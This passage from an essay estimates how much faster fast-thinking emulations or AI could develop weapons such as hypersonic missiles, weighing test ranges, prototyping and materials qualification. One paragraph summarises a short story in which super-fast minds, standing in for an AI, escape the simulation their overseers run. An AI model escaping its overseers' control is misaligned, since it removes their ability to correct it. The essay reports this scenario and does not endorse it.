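| Speedup from instant thinking alone | 2 | 6 |

In either case the project shrinks from 24 months to five. But emulations that had to use the old workshop would finish it twice as fast in one case and six times as fast in the other. With the printer as well, emulations that thought instantly would finish it in two months in both cases.

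If AI had been the only change, the physical steps could have filled no more than five of the original 24 months, about 21%, and the maximum possible speedup would have been at least 4.8-fold.

### Venom

Venom, an autonomous strike aircraft from the American companies Mach Industries and Divergent, went from the start of design to its first flight in 71 days. In Polygon Journal's *U.S. Firms test Venom Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, its makers attribute this speed to developing the hardware and software at the same time, which they say a shared simulation and control framework made possible. Mach also says it took four products from concept to flight test in 18 months.

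These companies are advertising their speed, and a first flight can mean anything from a short hop to a demanding trial. The dates are still useful, because people working at human speed met them. Ten weeks was enough for all the thinking, building and preparation that the first flight needed. Overlapping the tasks also saved some of the time that emulations would otherwise save, so a team that is already well organised may gain less from fast thinking than a slow team would.

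Divergent's chief executive expects to make thousands of airframes a year, but the 71 days are not evidence for this forecast of factory output.

### From one prototype to a weapon in service

Building and flying the first example of an aircraft like Venom needs at most 71 days, since that was the length of the whole project. For Aires Tide, the physical work up to the half-scale drop took at most roughly seven months. Major programmes have typically taken 11 years, about 56 times as long as Venom. Making and flying a single prototype therefore accounts for very little of an 11-year schedule for a small aircraft or missile. For a submarine, however, the first example is itself the product, and building it takes years.

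Putting a weapon into service takes much more than one flight. Aires Tide was a concept demonstrator that the laboratories did not intend for production, so nobody had to show that a hundred copies would behave alike, that the vehicle would still work after ten years in storage, or that ordinary troops could maintain it. The team also did not need many rounds of testing and fixing. Some of these tasks are physical and others are institutional.

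The fast projects and the slow programmes are therefore compatible with very different shares of time spent on physical steps. In a 132-month missile programme, physical steps might fill 20% of the schedule if the years after the first prototype go mostly on contracts, redesign and changing requirements. A team that thought and decided instantly could then finish in 26 months. If those years go mostly on repeated flights and trials of materials, the share might be 60%, and the same team would need 79 months. Neither GAO's averages nor the two demonstrators show which share is closer to the truth.

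Williams (2026), writing about Aires Tide in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, argues that AI and 3D printing together can produce new systems in a fraction of the usual time. He also writes that no "silver bullet" is likely to remove the conflict between speed and the engineering requirements of thermonuclear warheads, whose development is still "measured in years".

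## Building and testing prototypes

A missile that needs ten rounds of flight testing and fixing could take one year or ten to develop, depending on how long each round lasts. Emulations would shorten the thinking in each round. The rest of the time is spent in workshops and at test ranges, which people can improve in two ways that have very different effects on development time.

### Latency and throughput

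Better workshops and ranges can cut latency, the time each build or test takes, or raise throughput, the number completed in a given period. Suppose it takes three months to prepare a missile, fly it and study the data. A country with ten ranges could test ten different missiles at once and have all the results in three months. With one range it would need two and a half years. But if the ten flights are successive test-fix-test cycles for a single missile, they take two and a half years however many ranges the country has.

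Spare ranges can shorten the chain if the engineers are willing to waste flights. Suppose they face ten yes-or-no design choices. One flight settles each choice, and what they need to fly next depends on the answer. They could settle two choices in one round by flying three vehicles: one for the first choice, and one for each version of the second. Once they know the first answer, one of the three flights turns out to have been useless. Settling k choices in a round takes 2^k − 1 flights, so the programme could take:

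- ten rounds with 10 flights
- five rounds with 15 flights
- two rounds with 62 flights
- one round with 1,023 flights

Fast thinkers would suit this approach because someone has to design all the variants in advance. But it only works for choices the engineers already know they face. If a vehicle breaks up for a reason nobody anticipated, they have to go back to running tests one after another.

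### Building the next missile

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) and can manoeuvre in flight. The American programmes are a good test case because official auditors have described in detail their problems with building and testing the missiles.

The US Army and Navy buy the same hypersonic missile from one production line. According to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), the line can build at most six or seven missiles a year, and it needs to build 12 to keep production stable. Each missile takes far more days of hands-on work than the planners expected. The contractor found that one container of the coating that protects the missile from extreme heat was contaminated. Kits of parts arrive incomplete, so workers borrow from other kits, and they have sometimes had to take half-built missiles apart. The contractor recently increased its manufacturing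 staff from about 60 to 80, but new workers need about a year before they can work independently.

Emulations could fix some of these problems by rewriting the line's unclear work instructions, talking each worker through the job, and keeping better track of the kits. They would still have to wait for the supplier to replace a spoiled batch of coating.

New designs bring further delays. Workshops often have to make tooling first, such as moulds and the frames that hold parts in position, and some parts come from suppliers with long waiting lists. 3D printing avoids much of this delay, because the same printer can make a different shape the next day. Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* describes a test vehicle, flown in New Mexico in June 2025, whose makers printed the body instead of ordering a forging, which normally takes a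 long time to arrive. They still had to machine the body to its final shape, but they could then make more copies for later flights.

Testing can also take longer when there are no spare missiles. GAO reports that the Army and Navy programme bought 12 test articles for its prototype phase, of which only four were complete missiles. Several early tests had problems and gave no official result. Officials say that funding cuts left them with fewer test articles than planned, and that the missing ones could have filled the gaps left by those tests. The first launch from a ship slipped from 2025 to 2027. The two services also stopped building missiles until one had flown successfully, which made it hard for the contractor to keep the same people in the same jobs.

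Complete missiles flew successfully in December 2024 and April 2025, and Seapower's *Army and Navy Continue Tests of Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports another success on 26 March 2026, 11 months after the previous one.

The Air Force has less room for failure with its own hypersonic cruise missile, HACM, and has already cut the planned flights from seven to five. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, programme officials told GAO that the schedule has "effectively zero margin", and one serious failure would probably push some of those flights past the programme's five-year limit. To save time, the programme is testing parts while it finishes the design, the news site DefenseScoop reports. If a key part fails, the engineers may have to redesign it. The Air Force is risking waste to get a result sooner, much like the team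 that flies three vehicles to settle two choices.

### Waiting for a range

In a 2025 interview with Keith Button for the magazine Aerospace America, Iain Boyd, an aerospace professor at the University of Colorado, estimated that the United States had made about one hypersonic test flight a year for roughly 20 years. Boyd believes China flew "multiples of 10" times as many. Sassie Duggleby, who runs the rocket company Venus Aerospace, told Button that American customers had about 500 hypersonic payloads they wanted to fly in 2025 and that only a handful would get the chance. Her company hopes to sell such flights, so the figure of 500 may be too high.

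More frequent flight tests probably help, but they do not determine who gets a weapon first. Russia fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine while American programmes were still testing. The Kinzhal is adapted from an existing ballistic missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), so its designers presumably had fewer questions left to answer.

Rare flights also make engineers cautious. George Rumford, who directs the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, told the magazine Seapower that a programme might fly a complete weapon only once or twice a year because each flight costs so much. Engineers therefore make the outer shell thicker and heavier than necessary, which reduces the weapon's range and manoeuvrability. With more flights, they could build a better missile and finish it sooner.

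A flight test can be delayed even when the missile is ready. Long flights need a clear path and a safe place to come down, so American testers have mostly used the open ocean. *Flight test schedule for US hypersonic weapons at risk, says watchdog*, a Defense News article on an earlier GAO report, explains that the ships carrying the sensors may need weeks to reach their positions. Other missile programmes need the same ranges and equipment. Bad weather can postpone a launch, and if the vehicle sinks, the engineers have only the data it transmitted. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy paper, adds that contractors facing long waits apply to several ranges at once, which creates duplicate reviews and lengthens the queue.

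The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, says in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that American and enemy weapons now need far more airspace than the test ranges have. It wants long flight corridors over land, where instruments and targets can be placed on the ground. Two ships that collect data on missile flights are also nearing the end of their service lives. Their replacements should be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031.

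Engineers can answer some questions in wind tunnels without a flight, but the tunnels have limits. In 2014 the Institute for Defense Analyses found that no American facility could reproduce both the forces and the heat on a full-size vehicle at once above Mach 8 for as long as a real flight lasts. The Congressional Research Service lists several newer tunnels, mostly at universities. Will Dickson, whose company makes heat-resistant materials, complained to Button that some tunnels reach their advertised speed for only 20 milliseconds. Ground tests still catch simple faults, such as a fin that comes off, before they ruin an expensive flight.

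The number of tests a wind tunnel runs can depend heavily on demand. According to the U.S. Air Force, Tunnel 9, a major wind tunnel, made its 1,000th run in December 1984 and its 2,000th less than five years later, but the next thousand took more than 16 years. The physics of a run had not changed, so the tunnel was probably short of customers or money for much of that time. A government in a hurry could get far more runs from such a facility before building another.

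### Fifty flights a year

The Pentagon's main answer is MACH-TB, a programme that puts test equipment on commercial rockets and other vehicles. In January 2025 the Pentagon gave Kratos a five-year contract worth $1.45 billion for the programme. MACH-TB aims for up to 50 flights a year, according to Ryan in *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*. Doug Crowe, whose organisation helps the programme find suppliers, told Button that he expected it to reach that rate by 2027. At present, he said, engineers may wait six months or more to test a change. If the flight shows a fault, they wait again, so two changes can take a year.

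The Pentagon has 70 hypersonic programmes, according to *Cassowary Vex Mission Success* (Bistarkey, 2026), an article from its Defense Innovation Unit, so 50 flights a year split equally would give each programme fewer than one. Sharing rockets would allow more tests. One launch in November 2025 carried a main payload and eight smaller ones, and 50 launches like that would carry 450 payloads. But payloads on one rocket largely have to share a launch date and much of the same path, which suits a sensor or a sample of heat shield better than a complete missile.

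Reusable vehicles could cut the wait between flights. Stratolaunch, a California company, drops an uncrewed craft called Talon-A from a large aeroplane, and the craft lands after its flight. The Department of Defense reports that Talon-A flew in December 2024 and again within three months, in the first American reusable hypersonic flight tests since 1968. The company hopes eventually to fly every two or three weeks. Its chief executive puts the cost at about $3.2 million a flight, compared with $106 million for the older kind of test. At that price, the 62 flights in the two-round plan above would cost about $200 million. At GAO's estimate of $67 million for each Army and Navy missile, the missiles alone would cost more than $4 billion. Either way, 62 flights is more than the Pentagon aims to fly in a year.

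### How much shorter a cycle could be

When steps in a test cycle overlap, the cycle's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. In a fictional programme, five flights must take place in sequence, each building on the last. After each flight, engineers spend two months analysing the results and changing the design. They then request a range slot, which becomes available six months later, and the workshop spends four of those months building the next vehicle. Preparing the launch, flying and recovering the vehicle take one more month.

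| What changes | Months per cycle | Months for five flights | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 45 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 7 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Instant thinking, vehicle built in one month | 7 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Instant thinking, range always free | 5 | 25 | 1.8 |
| All three | 2 | 10 | 4.5 |

Building the vehicle faster does not shorten the programme while the range is busy, because the vehicle would sit in storage for longer. Fast thinking also shortens the programme by a larger proportion when the physical steps are short. With today's workshops and ranges, instant thinking cuts the programme by 22%. If the range were available and the build took one month, the programme would take 20 months at human speed, and instant thinking would halve it.

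Real projects are some way from the bottom row. The mission that Bistarkey describes flew on 27 February 2026, just under 36 months after the project started. It carried a three-metre, single-use craft with a 3D-printed metal airframe. She says that similar missions have typically taken eight years or more under traditional procurement, but some of the time saved came from a different kind of contract rather than from printing. The 36 months included developing the craft and modifying the rocket. Aires Tide, which had no engine and fell from a balloon, needed only months.

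Working round the clock would help where skilled labor is the constraint, as it seems to be on the Army and Navy production line. A machine running all week works 168 hours, compared with a person's usual 40, so at the same pace it could finish the same job in about a quarter of the time. There would be no gain where a part is already curing or cooling overnight.

### Small bodies for fast minds

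In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson points out that a human-sized body would feel far too sluggish to an emulation (an "em") running at 1,000 times human speed. The time a limb takes to swing and stop is roughly proportional to its length, so a mind that fast would feel at home in a body 1,000 times smaller than a person's, which is less than two millimetres tall.

Such bodies could make and repair small things very quickly, which would be useful for electronics. But the Army and Navy missile is nearly four storeys tall, and its range and payload determine its size. Heat takes four times as long to spread through a part that is twice as thick, so a thick part cools slowly however small and fast the workers are. A flight over a given distance at a given speed would also last just as long. Millions of tiny robots might still speed up work on a full-size missile by inspecting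 or assembling many sections at once, until the remaining jobs could no longer overlap.

Engineers can also test a smaller version of the vehicle, as the Aires Tide team did for its balloon drop. Smaller models are cheaper and often quicker to build. But air flow and heating do not change in simple proportion to the vehicle's size, so engineers have to calculate what a small model's results imply for the full-size weapon, then check those calculations. A scale model can reveal some faults early, but the full-size missile still needs flight tests.

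### Robots that build robots

Printing, reusable vehicles and longer shifts improve existing workshops and ranges. The research group Forethought makes the bolder argument that AI, once it has automated thinking, could also multiply the physical economy in three stages. Forethought calls this the industrial explosion.

First, AI would direct human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones and get advice from software as they worked. Forethought's researchers guess that this could double the average worker's output, that better management could triple the average firm's output, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which the researchers round down to about tenfold. They think this could happen within a few years.

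In the second stage, robots would do the manual work, including making more robots and the factories that produce them. Forethought estimates the speed of this loop in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines each year, which suggests that factories could double in number in about two years. Running them day and night under better management might cut that to one year. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Including the cost and time of building new factories raises this estimate towards a year or more. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

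The third stage involves very small machines that copy themselves in days or weeks, which would require technology that nobody has. Forethought supports this timescale by noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. As in Hanson's argument, small things can act and reproduce faster, so this stage could shorten some building times as well as multiply output.

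Forethought's researchers acknowledge that their estimates are rough. For a weapons programme, the more serious weakness is that the first two stages mainly increase throughput. Ten times as much factory output could supply enough vehicles and ranges to end the queue, and perhaps enough to fly several versions of a missile at once, but each flight in a chain would still have to wait for the one before. The researchers also treat factory output as interchangeable, but spare car production cannot provide a flight corridor.

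Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that manufacturing and testing will decide who benefits from very capable AI. He accepts that AI could cut the pace of military innovation from decades to weeks. But new designs for military hardware still have to be built, and robots remain clumsy at many of the jobs involved. He writes that when intelligence is plentiful, laboratories, production lines and test ranges become the scarce resources. He wants the United States to build flexible factories now and keep them busy with steady orders for cheap weapons that it replaces often.

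Lavelle and Forethought both expect physical capacity to become the limit once thinking is abundant. Lavelle treats that capacity as something a country must build in advance, while Forethought expects it to grow very fast once AI is in charge. The clumsy robots Lavelle describes are today's machines, and fast emulated engineers might improve them. Lavelle doesn't estimate how quickly capacity could grow. Forethought estimates a doubling time, but it applies only once the first robot factories are running.

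Judging by present-day projects, the first test facilities could be slow to build. The Pentagon considered more than 1,600 places for new long-distance flight corridors and chose three, in Australia, Alaska and New Mexico. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that flights in the American corridors could begin by 2029 if approval moves at the usual speed. The Navy cannot test its hypersonic missile from a submarine until it has an underwater launch facility, which it expects in fiscal year 2030. The replacement data-collecting ships received funding in fiscal year 2025 and will take another five or six years. Trimble's *U.S. Hypersonic Push Exposes Deep Industry, Testing Gaps* describes chronic shortages of suppliers, workers and testing.

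Much of this delay is specific to peacetime. Emulated lawyers could draft an environmental review in an afternoon, and a frightened government could skip it, but the new ships would still need a shipyard, steel and welders. If the first robot-built factories took as long as those ships, a rival with fast emulations could have its missile before the factories opened. The fictional ten-year programme described earlier would finish in under four years if thinking and decisions were 100 times faster, even with no improvement in its workshops.

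## Materials qualification and ageing

The fictional ten-year programme allotted only ten months to physical work on materials. That could be enough if its engineers built the weapon from metals and electronic parts that other programmes had already proved. A new material would probably take much longer. Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, says that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into engineering use (quoted in 詹, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily).

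To develop a new material, scientists have to find a candidate, meaning a composition and structure that should have useful properties. Somebody then has to make it, and engineers have to qualify it by showing that it will perform as required whichever batch a part comes from. Computers now find candidates extremely quickly, so making and qualifying them takes most of the time.

### What the tests have to show

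One good sample is enough to show that a new steel can be strong, but a designer needs to know how weak the worst piece might be. Handbooks therefore list "allowables", the strengths that designers may rely on. An "A-basis" allowable is a strength that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. The American handbook for aerospace metals requires 100 strength measurements from ten separate batches to set one, according to *Probabilistic Property Prediction of Ultra High Strength Corrosion-Resistant Steel* (Jung and Tufts, 2007).

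A strength test takes minutes, because a machine pulls a bar until it breaks. Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, takes longer to measure. A machine that loads a sample 20 times a second needs nearly six days to reach ten million cycles. Ultrasonic machines get there in about eight minutes, but they can heat the metal, and they leave corrosion almost no time to act. Continuous salt spray tests can also mislead engineers, because an alloy that does well in the spray may do worse on a ship, where it keeps drying out and getting wet again.

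The slowest tests measure creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under a steady load. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) began a project in 1966 to find out how much load Japanese steels could bear for 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years. According to *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020), the laboratory has 500 creep machines, and some samples have lasted more than 300,000 hours. The time to break differed about tenfold between batches of the same steel that all met the specification.

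3D-printed metal is also hard to qualify, because its properties vary with the machine, the powder and even the position within a part. *Qualification for Additive Manufacturing Materials, Processes, and Parts*, a 2014 web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates that full qualification by testing takes 5 to 15 years, often with many thousands of tests and a cost in the millions of dollars. A minor change to the process means starting again. The upper end of that range may be out of date, but *Interpretable Material Spatial Intelligence for Discovery of Governing Microstructural Features* (2026) still gives months for one round of building and testing and often years for a full campaign. For critical printed parts, *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), from the US aerospace trade association AIA, also calls for data on crack growth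 and resistance to fracture. Conventional metals are slow too. Bihlman's *Additive manufacturing for aerospace standards as a path forward* estimates that a new aerospace alloy costs $2 million to $10 million and takes up to ten years.

Most of these tests can run side by side, unlike the flights in a test-fix-test cycle. A laboratory with enough machines could pull a hundred bars in a day. Money and equipment could therefore shorten qualification a great deal, but not below the length of the longest single test.

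### Nine years for a steel

The development of the steel Ferrium M54 shows which steps can take years. QuesTek, a small American company that designs alloys by computer, developed it for the US Navy, which used it in the T-45 training jet for the hook shank, the arm holding the hook that catches a wire on a carrier's deck. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* traces the project from 2007 to 2015.

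| Stage | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 | Computer models and small melts narrow down the composition |
| Development | 28 | Small samples, then a 1,500-pound (680 kg) batch |
| Manufacturing | 54 | Three 12-ton batches and the first three hook shanks |
| Deployment | 16 | The first production order |

Instant design would have saved eight months out of nine years, a speedup of about 1.08. Fast thinkers could also have helped later, for example when the machining company had trouble cutting the thin walls of the real, harder parts after practising on a softer version of the steel.

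Much of the remaining time was spent waiting. QuesTek depended on a series of small-business grants, each with its own application and review, and its suppliers had to fit small trial batches between their ordinary orders. NIST concludes that dedicated medium-sized equipment would have sped up the early increase in batch size. A government in a hurry could have paid for that equipment and skipped the grant cycles, so nine years is well above the physical minimum.

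### Using heat to save time

For tests of ageing, the main shortcut is heat. Many kinds of decay are chemical reactions or movements of atoms, which happen faster at higher temperatures. Engineers estimate how much faster with the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the atoms or molecules must cross for the change to happen. The constant k converts temperature into energy and is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. T_use and T_test are the storage and test temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

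Suppose an electronic part degrades with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and engineers want to know how well it will survive ten years at 25°C. They put it in an oven at 85°C.

1. The temperatures are 298.15 and 358.15 kelvin, so the bracket is 1/298.15 − 1/358.15 = 0.000562.
2. E/k is 0.7 divided by 8.617 × 10⁻⁵, or about 8,120.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 4.56, and exp(4.56) is about 96.

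The part ages about 96 times faster in the oven, so ten years take about 38 days, however fast the engineers think.

The answer depends heavily on E. If the true value were 0.6 eV, the acceleration factor would be only 50, and 38 days would equal about five years of ageing. Engineers therefore have to measure E by ageing samples at several temperatures.

A hotter oven shortens the test further but can also cause a different kind of decay. At 125°C the formula gives an acceleration of more than 900, so ten years of ageing take about four days. But an adhesive might soften at 100°C and let a joint slip, which would never happen in a storeroom.

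The more dangerous mistake is to miss a second kind of decay that heat speeds up much less. Suppose the part also degrades through a process with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. The 85°C oven accelerates this process by a factor of only seven, so the 38-day test covers about nine months of it, and the part could pass and then fail in its third year.

### Steels that weakened late

Engineers estimate the creep life of power station steels with formulas such as the Larson–Miller parameter, T × (C + log t), where T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to breaking in hours and C is a constant, often about 20. Under a given load, a steel should break at the same value of the parameter whatever the temperature. If it would last 100,000 hours at 550°C, it should last about 3,700 hours, or five months, at 600°C. At 650°C it should last only about 200 hours, but the American boiler code recommends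 leaving out tests shorter than 500 hours.

For three widely used steels, Grades 91, 92 and 122, these estimates were too high. Long tests showed that the steels weakened abruptly late in life, and the authorities reduced the stresses designers could use. Sawada (2026), in *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure*, explains the mechanism in Grade 91. Under the high loads used to shorten tests, the steel's hardened structure softens evenly, but under lower loads, closer to those in service, softening starts along the boundaries of the original crystals. Sawada also reports that graphite, which can start a fracture, had formed in a carbon steel after about 233,000 hours (27 years) at 400°C, although Japanese standards mention this change only above 425°C.

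Better analysis can recover some of the lost accuracy. Sawada describes a method that treats the high-load and low-load data separately, which is useful even when very long tests are scarce. But using it requires knowing that a second kind of decay exists, and people discovered that in these steels by waiting for it to appear.

Creep over 100,000 hours matters little for a missile that is hot for a few minutes, though it matters more for a jet engine. Ageing in storage affects almost every weapon, because seals, adhesives and electronics decay. How much testing for it delays a programme depends partly on the shelf life a government wants. If the government expects to use its missiles within two years, the part in the example needs only eight days in the 85°C oven.

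### Attempts to shorten qualification

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to reduce testing through a programme called Accelerated Insertion of Materials. Its method predicts allowables by combining measurements from a few batches with computer models of how composition and heat treatment vary. Jung and Tufts describe QuesTek's use of it on an earlier steel, Ferrium S53, as the first on a material still in development. QuesTek's team estimated the steel's A-basis strength from three full-scale batches. S53 flew in 2010 as landing gear on the US Air Force's T-38 trainer, and according to ASM International, a professional society for materials engineers, it was the first computer-designed alloy to fly.

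QuesTek did the same for M54. The prediction gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for three hook shanks and their rig tests before the handbook had approved the steel. The handbook still required ten batches for its formal allowables, which took longer to produce. The method therefore saved time mainly by letting the Navy start making parts while the remaining data came in. The new hook shanks lasted more than twice as long on the rig as the old ones.

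The US Materials Genome Initiative, launched in 2011, set out to halve the time and cost of bringing new materials into use, mainly through computer models and shared data. China adopted the same target, which Zhang says the world has still not met after more than ten years. NIST presents M54 steel as an example of the initiative's goal of a new material in under ten years, but QuesTek began work on it four years before the initiative existed, so the steel is better evidence for the computer tools than for the initiative.

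A Northwestern University professor told Guangming Daily that alloys which once took 20 years to develop may now take six months to three years. QuesTek's M54 fits this claim if development ends with a recipe and a specification, which the company had after three years, but the first production order came six years later.

For 3D-printed parts, the most ambitious shortcut is to demonstrate a material's performance in a computer model and confirm it with a few tests. According to *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026), American aviation manufacturers use such models to design materials and processes, but regulators and the companies' own safety offices do not yet accept them as evidence for qualification. Some Federal Aviation Administration rules rely entirely on test data. A comprehensive set of allowables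 for one printed material and one process still costs more than $1 million and takes more than 18 months.

A defence ministry could change its rules more easily than a civil regulator, but the models would still have to be accurate. Glaessgen and colleagues warn that models can be badly wrong outside the range in which engineers have checked them against measurements. The group considers some tools ready for regular use, such as those that predict the stresses left inside a part after manufacture. The Pentagon also funded a $2 million call for projects that use AI to predict allowables for printed metal. Digital Engineering 24/7 (2026) reported the winners in June, so results will take a while.

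### From prediction to a real material

AI has had its largest effect on finding candidate materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME model predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. In July 2026 an AI system called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million structures and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at the earlier rate of about 2,500 new stable structures a year, researchers would have needed more than a century to discover as many as GNoME predicted. They list hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth among the uses of new materials. But their comparison counts predicted structures as discoveries. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence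 of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, and used X-rays to see what had formed. Only three compounds were both new and arranged as a database had predicted. A fourth formed a new structure that differed from the prediction. Ten others were disordered, with two or more elements mixed at random over positions that the prediction had assigned to a single element.

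Fast readers would have avoided some of the wasted effort. The team learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that other scientists had already made three of its compounds. Choosing a familiar kind of chemistry also helps, since an earlier group that stayed within one well-understood family made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried.

Robots can speed up the making of materials. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds. The A-Lab team later corrected its count to 36 out of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to its own prediction software. Making dozens of compounds that quickly with little human help is impressive even if none was new to science.

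*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the laboratory, in which AI did the planning and heating was the main limit on speed. AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for materials that conduct lithium ions, for use in batteries. For each sample, the robots needed 19 minutes to weigh out the powders, 20 to mix them and 37 to prepare the heated product for X-rays. Heating took 21 hours on average. If the robots and the planning had taken no time at all, each sample would have been finished only about 6% sooner. The team ran two furnaces that held up to six samples each, so its 352 samples needed at least 26 days of heating. More furnaces would have let the team heat more samples at once, but each sample would have taken just as long.

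The number of samples that were both pure and reasonably conductive rose from one in the first 75 that the agents proposed to four in the last 75. The improvement is encouraging, but with numbers this small it could easily be partly luck.

Knowing how to make a material is often a problem in itself. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for electrical insulators that carry heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. The best model found an average of four candidates per run by calculation, but only one material found by any of the seven had a plausible recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

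Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery over the past five or six years. Chemists already have more than 100,000 structures of metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals. The German chemist Jürgen Caro thinks the important task is to make these survive moisture and impurities rather than to develop another 100,000.

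## Whether better thinking can reduce the number of experiments

In the fictional ten-year programme, engineers who thought a hundred times faster still built and flew every vehicle that today's engineers would. But people fly tests to learn things they can't work out in advance, and engineers with centuries to think between flights might work out more of those things. If they needed half as many flights, the programme would be much shorter, even though each flight took just as long.

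### How thinking can save a flight

Suppose that a missile breaks up in the air and its engineers can list 32 possible causes, all equally likely. If each new flight can check only one cause, they may need 31 flights. More thinking could cut that number in three ways:

- **Ruling out causes on paper.** If calculations and the records of earlier flights eliminate 24 causes, eight remain, and checking them one at a time takes at most seven flights.
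- **Choosing better flights.** Engineers could replace the parts behind half of the suspected causes and see whether the missile still breaks up. Each such flight halves the list, so three flights are enough for eight causes.
- **Learning more from each flight.** If the sensors can separate four groups of causes instead of two, each flight cuts the list to a quarter, and two flights are enough.

Better thinking then reduces the number of flights from 31 to two. This saving requires that the true cause is on the list and that every flight produces a clear result. Good engineers already do some of this, so the gain over present practice would be smaller.

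### The falling apple

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this reasoning to its extreme in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures sent by beings who run our universe as a computer simulation. A new picture arrives every ten years, and the people on Earth, who are much cleverer on average than people today, spend each decade analysing the latest one. After three pictures they understand much of the physics of the senders' world, and they eventually escape into it. Half a billion years of human history pass in three of the senders' days.

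The people in the story stand for a fast AI, but they also resemble fast emulations, since their main advantage is time. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The only strict limit he accepts is that one yes-or-no observation cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. By that rule, the engineers with 32 equally likely causes need at least five yes-or-no results, however clever they are.

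A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the evidence for relativity isn't in the video. Two small apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On the video they fall side by side without moving towards each other. To a viewer who knows nothing about the Earth, this is evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind to measure the attraction between two objects in a room.

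Even a large photograph taken with the lens cap on holds far more data than anyone needs to write down the equations of relativity, so the amount of data in an image doesn't show how much physics can be learned from it. The 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal accepts that an AI could have reached today's physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but not without those experiments.

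This reply is convincing about the apple but weaker against the rest of the story, where useful new evidence keeps arriving and the people learn more from the senders' physics papers than the senders had. A missing sensor in a missile test has the same effect as the lens cap. If nobody measured the temperature near the joint that failed, engineers could study the recording for a thousand years and still have two explanations that fit it equally well. They would do better to use that time before the flight to work out where the sensors should go.

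### "Extremely optimised experiments"

That is close to the more moderate argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). If physical experiments hold research back, they argue, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful ones, running them and analysing the data in great detail. Researchers could also re-examine existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some experiments must follow one another and that extra thinking has diminishing returns, but they still think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

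Part of their case does not apply to emulations working on weapons. They point out that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow drug trials. A missile programme cannot make up for slow flight tests with faster mathematics. They also expect AI researchers to be better suited to science than any human brain, which would not be true of emulated engineers.

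The argument about reusing data applies more directly. Emulations could reread the records of every earlier flight and look for patterns that nobody had time to find. But they would first need access to the records, and contractors can be slow to hand them over.

### Putting a number on substitution

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. The economist Benjamin Jones opens a 2026 paper on AI in research with his remark. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question:

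Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, C is cognitive work and E is experiments, each measured relative to its level today, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much cognitive work contributes. The exponent r determines how easily thought replaces experiments, and the *elasticity of substitution* is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thought, a laboratory minimizing the cost of the same output will raise its ratio of thought to experiments by 2%.

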